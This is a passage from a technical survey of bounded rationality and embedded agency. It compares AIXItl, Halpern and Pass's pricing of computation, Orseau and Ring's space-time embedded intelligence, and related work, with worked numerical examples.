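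Another suggestion was that Rob should run hot all the time, so that Omega can learn nothing from his temperature. If Omega always defects, it gets 1 per round. If it always cooperates and Rob exploits it in a fraction x of the rounds, Omega averages 2(1 − x), which is more than 1 if x is below ½. Rob would then average 2 + x, or up to nearly 2.5. Against an Omega that adapts in this way, AIXItl's constant heat would not be a disadvantage. Soares replied that the Omega in his game openly follows a fixed rule, and that a good agent should be able to take advantage of this.

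The longest dispute was about interference with the agent's computation. Soares argued that AIXItl would have no reason to protect its memory from a cosmic ray. It might detect that the contents of a chip match its calculations, but it would predict its future decisions as if those calculations took place elsewhere. The definition of V_ξ supports him, because it assumes that p will choose every remaining action and does not account for damage that makes p choose differently.

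One answer is that ξ includes environments that ignore the agent's actions from some cycle onwards. In such an environment, the destruction of the computer appears as a loss of control over the robot. Suppose the robot can earn 10 units of reward, using a shield reduces that reward by 1, and there is a 20% chance that radiation will immediately destroy an unshielded computer. The expected reward is 9 with the shield and 8 without it, so an agent with these beliefs would use the shield.

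Partial damage is harder to handle, because if the robot continues to act on corrupted code, the environment program has to contain that code and compute its decisions. Such a program exists for AIXItl, since AIXItl is computable and ξ sets no limit on computing time. But running a corrupted copy of the vote takes about 2^l · t steps, and a candidate has only t, so the candidate would need a shortcut to include this possibility in its claim.

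AIXItl would also have to give these environments enough weight before its first serious accident, since it may not get a chance to learn from one. Participants on both sides accepted that no agent can do well in every environment where a single mistake is fatal. A designer could reduce the danger by building in caution, much as Hutter suggests for robots with batteries. That would protect the computer, but AIXItl's calculations would still not be part of the world it predicts.

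Soares preferred to study self-modification in models designed for it, such as one by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes how the environment in that model computes the agent and limits its resources. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) also starts from an environment that simulates the agent as part of its own computation.

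## Frameworks that charge for computation in other ways

Bounded optimality can account for effects of computation such as heat or battery use by listing each one among the agent's actions. Two other approaches are more general. One includes a penalty for each program's computation in the utility function. The other makes the program part of the environment, which then carries out the computation.

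### A price for every program

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe two traditions in game theory. Rubinstein (1986) penalized players for using complicated strategies. Neyman limited how much players could compute but didn't penalize computation within the limit. Bounded optimality resembles Neyman's approach, because a program on M can do any amount of computation that doesn't delay its actions.

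Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, develop Rubinstein's idea into a general theory of decisions. The decision-maker chooses a program p, which receives an input x and outputs an action O(p, s, x), where s is the unknown state of the world. A complexity function C(p, s, x) assigns a number to the computation. This can stand for running time, memory, the size of the program, or even the difficulty of thinking of it. The expected utility of p is

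V(p) = Σ Pr(s, x) · u(s, x, O(p, s, x), C(p, s, x)), summed over all states s and inputs x

In their main example, a program is given a number below 2^40 and must either answer whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1. A program that takes more than 2^20 steps loses 10. Suppose also that a wrong answer is worth −10. The table compares five programs under two distributions of inputs.

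| Program | All numbers equally likely | Half the inputs prime |
|---|---|---|
| Always pass | 1 | 1 |
| Always answer "not prime" | 9.3 | 0 |
| Answer "not prime" to even numbers, otherwise pass | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Exact test that exceeds 2^20 steps | 0 | 0 |
| Exact test that finishes in time | 10 | 10 |

Always answering "not prime" does well under the first distribution because only about 4% of these numbers are prime. The slow exact test is always right, but the charge makes it worse than passing.

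The value of learning a fast exact test is the score in the last row minus the score of the best program the decision-maker already has. Halpern and Pass estimate this value at close to 9 when half the inputs are prime, because they expect the best known program to score little more than 1. This seems too high if the non-primes are typical numbers. About half of them are even, so a program that checks only the last binary digit already scores 3.3, and the fast test adds at most 6.7.

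Standard decision theory has no such value, because it assumes that everyone already knows the consequences of what they know. In another example, a safe with a 40-digit binary combination contains a secret worth $1,000,000. The first 20 digits contain no information about the secret, so learning them has a standard value of zero. But for an agent that can try 2^20 combinations, learning them raises its expected winnings from about 95 cents to the full million. Halpern and Pass define the value of a faster computer similarly, as the resulting increase in the best achievable expected utility. Asymptotic bounded optimality also uses a faster machine, but only to test whether some speed-up is enough to match a rival, and it assigns no value to the speed-up.

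Their states can also include mathematical impossibilities, such as a composite number being prime. This lets a decision-maker be uncertain about facts it lacks the time to compute. In Savage's bet on a digit of π, each of the ten programs that print a digit without calculating can then have a one-in-ten chance of being right. This ranking is easier to use than the one in Definition 6, but it depends on the decision-maker's guesses about mathematics.

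It also matters whether the decision-maker chooses a program before or after seeing the number. If the choice comes after, the best program is one that immediately prints the right answer for that number. Finding that program requires solving the problem, but its running time doesn't include that work. Halpern and Pass avoid this in most of their applications by having the decision-maker choose before seeing the input, as the designer does in bounded optimality.

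### Prices in games

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) applies the same idea to games. Each player chooses a program, and a player's utility can depend on the complexity of everyone's programs. For example, a player may care about being faster than an opponent.

Subtracting a penalty for computation from players' payoffs can leave a game without an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The penalty is 1 for a program that always makes the same move and 2 for a program that chooses at random. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move earns at least as much as any random mixture and has a smaller penalty, so neither player would randomise. But if both make fixed moves, at least one player isn't winning and could switch to the winning move without increasing the penalty, so no pair of programs is an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass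 prove that equilibria exist under certain conditions, such as when randomising adds no penalty.

They don't charge players for working out which program is best. They consider this appropriate when the players have enough experience to know how the programs behave. As in bounded optimality, the search happens before the scored computation begins, although C can include a charge for finding or switching to a new program.

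A program can limit its own computation after it has been chosen. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) considers players who start a long computation and realise partway through that they have learned enough. They may also choose to forget what they have learned if remembering it reduces their utility.

Charging an agent for computation can explain some apparent mistakes. Suppose an agent has to guess a hidden bit from a long series of signals, each correct 70% of the time. A correct guess adds 1 to its utility, and reading a signal subtracts 0.03. If the agent decides in advance how many signals to read and follows the majority, its expected utility is 0.67 after one signal, 0.694 after three and 0.687 after five. It should therefore read three signals and ignore the rest, which an observer might call a bias towards first impressions. If reading a signal subtracts only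 0.01, the agent should read eleven.

### Where the price comes from

Halpern and Pass leave the complexity function abstract so that it can represent many kinds of penalty for computation. In the 2014 paper they acknowledge that the framework restricts behaviour very little, and that the restrictions come from particular assumptions about the penalties. This is a weakness if the theorist can choose the penalties freely, because any program becomes the best if the penalties on all the others are high enough. An explanation of human behaviour therefore needs independent evidence about the penalties.

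Sometimes the environment determines what an agent gives up by computing. For example, the battery of the robot goalkeeper on 3M lasts for 1,200 instructions. Calculating the side takes 6 instructions and saves every penalty, while guessing takes 1 and saves half. If we ignore the instructions needed to choose between these methods, the best plan depends on how many penalties the robot will face.

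| Penalties | Best use of the battery | Expected saves | Value of one more instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | calculate every time | 100 | 0 |
| 600 | calculate 120 times, guess 480 times | 360 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 | guess 1,200 times, then stop | 600 | 0.5 |

If the robot faces 600 penalties, five more instructions let it replace one guess with a calculation, which adds half a save, so each instruction is worth 0.1 saves. If it faces 100 penalties, the battery has charge left over, so extra instructions are worth nothing.

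A designer who sets one deduction per instruction by hand will get some of these cases wrong. With a deduction of 0.05, calculating appears to be worth 0.7 and guessing 0.45, so the robot calculates every time and runs out of power after 200 of the 600 penalties, although the best plan saves 360. With a deduction of 0.2, it always guesses and saves only half of the 100 penalties it could have saved. If the battery is part of the model, the designer doesn't need to set a deduction, because wasting power reduces the number of later saves.

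A constant penalty for computation also fails to account for thresholds. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a box from which an agent can take one prize. A long calculation would let the agent take all ten, but the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat. If the designer subtracts 5 for the calculation, taking all ten appears to be worth 10 − 5 = 5, which is more than the 1 from a single prize, so the agent runs the calculation and ends up with nothing. A penalty above 9 gives the right answer here, but would also discourage useful calculations of the same length where there is no thermometer.

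### A price or a fixed budget

Anyone who compares agents by experiment faces a similar choice. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) consider giving an agent unlimited time and weighting its performance by the resources it uses. They call this "seriously flawed" because a "hyperactive" agent can exploit it by acting randomly at enormous speed. If the score is reward per second, an agent that earns 0.9 in a second scores 0.9, while a random agent that earns 0.001 in a millionth of a second scores 1,000. The problem comes from dividing by time. Subtracting a small time penalty from the reward for a single task avoids it, because the random agent still scores at most 0.001.

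Schaul and colleagues prefer to fix a total time budget and measure the reward an agent can earn within it. The agent first practises without being scored, then chooses when to start the evaluation. The environment then resets, and the agent can't go back to practising. Its score is its average reward over the evaluation episodes it completes. Averaging prevents an agent from winning just by completing more episodes, but it also reduces the reward for speed. If the environment waits for each action, an agent that completes one perfect episode beats one that completes a thousand episodes at 99%. This is one reason it matters that they prefer an environment that continues while the agent thinks and treats each moment of delay as a "pass".

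One framework includes the computation budget in each environment's description. A larger budget makes the environment more complex and so gives it less weight. A test can then cover many budgets, but someone still has to choose the weights. The framework's test procedure measures only time, so two agents with the same timing get the same score even if one uses more energy.

*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) penalizes observing, acting and computing separately. In its equations, however, the environment's next state depends only on its present state and the agent's external action, so the heat produced by computing can't change a thermometer's reading. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) considers "work-bounded agents", whose work includes reading observations, selecting computations, storing and using the results, and updating beliefs. Because an agent can do a computation once and reuse the result,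 the comparison is between whole courses of future action, and it counts the work of choosing what to keep.

In Halpern and Pass's framework, the penalty for computation can include delay and the harm from heat, and a program can stop its own computation. The state of the world can affect both a program's output and its complexity, so the framework could represent a power cut. But the designer has to specify each of these effects, because the framework doesn't derive the penalty from a model of the processor and its surroundings.

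### An environment that computes the agent

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), remove the need to penalize computation separately by making the processor part of the environment. They present their definition as a combination of Russell's bounded optimality and Shane Legg's measure of intelligence. That measure adds up an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. It ignores computing time, and AIXI has the highest score.

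Their definition limits a program's computing steps per interaction and its memory, which has to hold both its code and its working data. At each interaction, the program outputs an action and the program that will run next, so it can modify itself. The best initial program is the one with the highest expected utility under a universal distribution like ξ. This is essentially bounded optimality with Hutter's beliefs and explicit self-modification. Finding the best program is incomputable, though the program itself is computable.

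Next, they let the environment change the agent's code and memory. The program proposes its successor, but the environment determines the actual one. At this stage, an external computer still runs the agent, with unlimited time. No agent can now do as well as every other agent in all environments, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives a reward of 0 to that agent's code and 1 to any other.

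Finally, they remove the external computer. The agent is now a pattern of bits in the environment, like a program stored on one tape of a larger machine, and the environment's own laws determine how those bits change. Writing p₁ for the initial program and p_t for the contents of the agent's part of the environment at step t, the value equation is

V(p₁…p_(t−1)) = Σ ρ(p_t | p₁…p_(t−1)) · [γ_t u(p₁…p_t) + V(p₁…p_t)], summed over all possible p_t

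- ρ is the probability that the environment produces p_t, given everything that has happened in the agent's part so far.
- u is the utility of this history, between 0 and 1.
- γ_t is the weight given to step t. The weights of all steps add up to 1.
- The final V is the value of everything that happens later.

The best agent is the initial program with the highest V(p₁) among programs of at most l bits. Without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only to the initial program, which can then grow as far as the environment allows. There is no separate limit on time because the environment determines how much computation takes place.

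The equation has no separate actions or percepts. The agent and its surroundings affect each other through changes to shared bits. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells. Its utility is 1 as long as a pattern called its "heart" survives, and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart.

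Suppose in this example that four steps after the start each have weight ¼, and that gliders destroy an unprotected heart with probability 0.2 per step. A program can calculate how to build a shield that makes the heart safe.

| Program | Chance of survival after each step | V |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.80, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Shield after two steps | 0.80, 0.64, 0.64, 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Same shield after four steps | 0.80, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 | 0.59 |
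| Shield after two steps, but the calculation sends out debris that raises the risk to 0.3 until then | 0.70, 0.49, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.54 |

Delay, side effects and interference all change a program's value without a separate penalty. The program may contain instructions for monitoring and stopping its own calculation, but the definition doesn't require them.

The environment can also corrupt an agent without destroying it. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up nuclear sites, where radiation can flip bits and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to the dangerous rooms, each time planning to behave properly, much as Soares expected it to ignore cosmic rays. In Orseau and Ring's equation, ρ can assign a high probability to a corrupted p_t after the robot enters such a room, so the initial program's value also depends on what the corrupted program does.

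### Bounded optimality as a special case

One can derive Definition 6 from Orseau and Ring's final equation by choosing the right environment, though they don't do so themselves. Let ρ describe a world that contains machine M, which can run every program of up to l bits, and one of the designer's environments, chosen with the designer's probabilities. At every tick, this world runs M for its usual number of instructions, passes the resulting action to the environment, and stores the new percept and internal state, but it never changes the code.

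The history must also include the states the designer cares about. Orseau and Ring allow this, because the part of the world that u examines can grow after the first step to include the whole environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the designer can put all the weight γ on its last step and let u be the utility of the whole history, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V(p₁) then equals V(p, M, **E**), and the best initial program is p_opt.

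Bounded optimality is therefore a special case in which the processor always runs at the same speed and nothing can damage the program. The designer can represent kM by changing ρ so that the processor runs k times faster, and overheating by making the processor's speed depend on its temperature.

AIXItl can also be one of the possible initial programs in the equation. The environment would then determine how the computation used in its vote counts against it.

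### What the equation leaves to the designer

The generality comes from ρ, which has to contain the laws of physics, the hardware and everything else that matters. Soares objects that Orseau and Ring's problem starts with a ρ that already describes our beliefs about the environment, so it gives little guidance on how an agent inside the world should form such beliefs. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we "greatly lack insight into ρ".

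The agent can't consider all possible environments, because it is smaller than the world that contains it. Soares gives the example of a predictor that considers only environments that run for at most t steps per turn. Checking all these environments takes the predictor more than t steps per turn, so any world that contains it must also run for more than t steps per turn. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to its own existence.

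In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) raise a more general difficulty with how an agent is supposed to optimise. The usual argmax assumes a function from actions to outcomes, as in a video game where the player is outside the game and can try different buttons. An agent inside the world has no such function, because its own choice is one of the facts about that world.

They show how this can go wrong with an agent that has to choose between $5 and $10. The agent searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. If it proves "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0", it takes the $5. The second half of the statement is then trivially true, because the agent never takes the $10. Proving the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable, so with enough time to search, the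 agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Orseau and Ring avoid this problem because their argmax compares initial programs from the outside, so the agent doesn't have to calculate its own value. Whether the best program reasons about itself depends on whether this helps in its environment. But as Orseau and Ring acknowledge, the equation then describes a choice made by programmers, who are also part of the world. Those programmers, or an agent that rewrites itself, still face Demski and Garrabrant's problem of how to evaluate choices they won't make.

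Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that Orseau and Ring's model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but it makes so few assumptions that they "are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence". This complaint is reasonable, because the Game of Life example gives definite answers only after one specifies the gliders, the shield and the debris, and Definition 6 follows only after one builds M into ρ. Orseau and Ring also concede that for narrow tasks their framework may be a step backwards from Russell's, because it hides the loop of actions and percepts.

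### Predicting one's own actions

Wyeth and Hutter's theorems concern a different way of embedding AIXI, called "joint AIXI". It uses a universal distribution to predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence, so its actions can be evidence about the world. Ordinary AIXI predicts only the percepts and treats its actions as inputs from outside.

This change can prevent the agent from learning even a simple environment. Suppose each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's distribution assigns to the correct rewards falls to zero. Under AIXI's mixture ξ, this probability stays above a fixed positive number, because this environment has a fixed share of the mixture's weight.

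The harmful sequence is incomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose it. The universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if these probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the distribution eventually predicts each percept with near certainty in any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Neither result assumes a limit on computing time. Wyeth now doubts that the theory of AIXI can directly address bounded rationality, since an unbounded agent has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad.

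In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), agents also predict their own actions along with their percepts. Each agent has beliefs about "universes" that contain itself and its surroundings. This matters when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If it expects the copy to make the same choice, its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it may do better to cooperate.

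The idealised agents use reflective oracles to make such mutual predictions consistent. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Wyeth and Hutter describe an earlier version of AIXI with such an oracle as computationally unbounded. The idealised agents of Meulemans and colleagues also get self-knowledge with no penalty for running time, so an agent's score doesn't fall however long it takes to predict that its copy will cooperate.

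*The World Is Bigger!* does limit the agent's resources. Its agent is an automaton that the environment simulates in a finite region, and the size of the automaton's internal state limits what it can do. There are therefore sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce. Instead of reward, the agent maximises "interactivity":

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

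K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, with or without access to the past. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its behaviour is simple, and so does one that acts at random, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires complex behaviour that becomes predictable from experience.

K measures program length, so a program that runs for a billion years counts the same as one of equal length that runs for a second. In the paper's experiments, the agents use an approximation based on prediction errors. Deep linear networks sustained higher interactivity when they were wider or deeper, and the score did not deduct anything for the extra computation. The framework thus limits memory by bounding internal state, but does not separately penalize running time.
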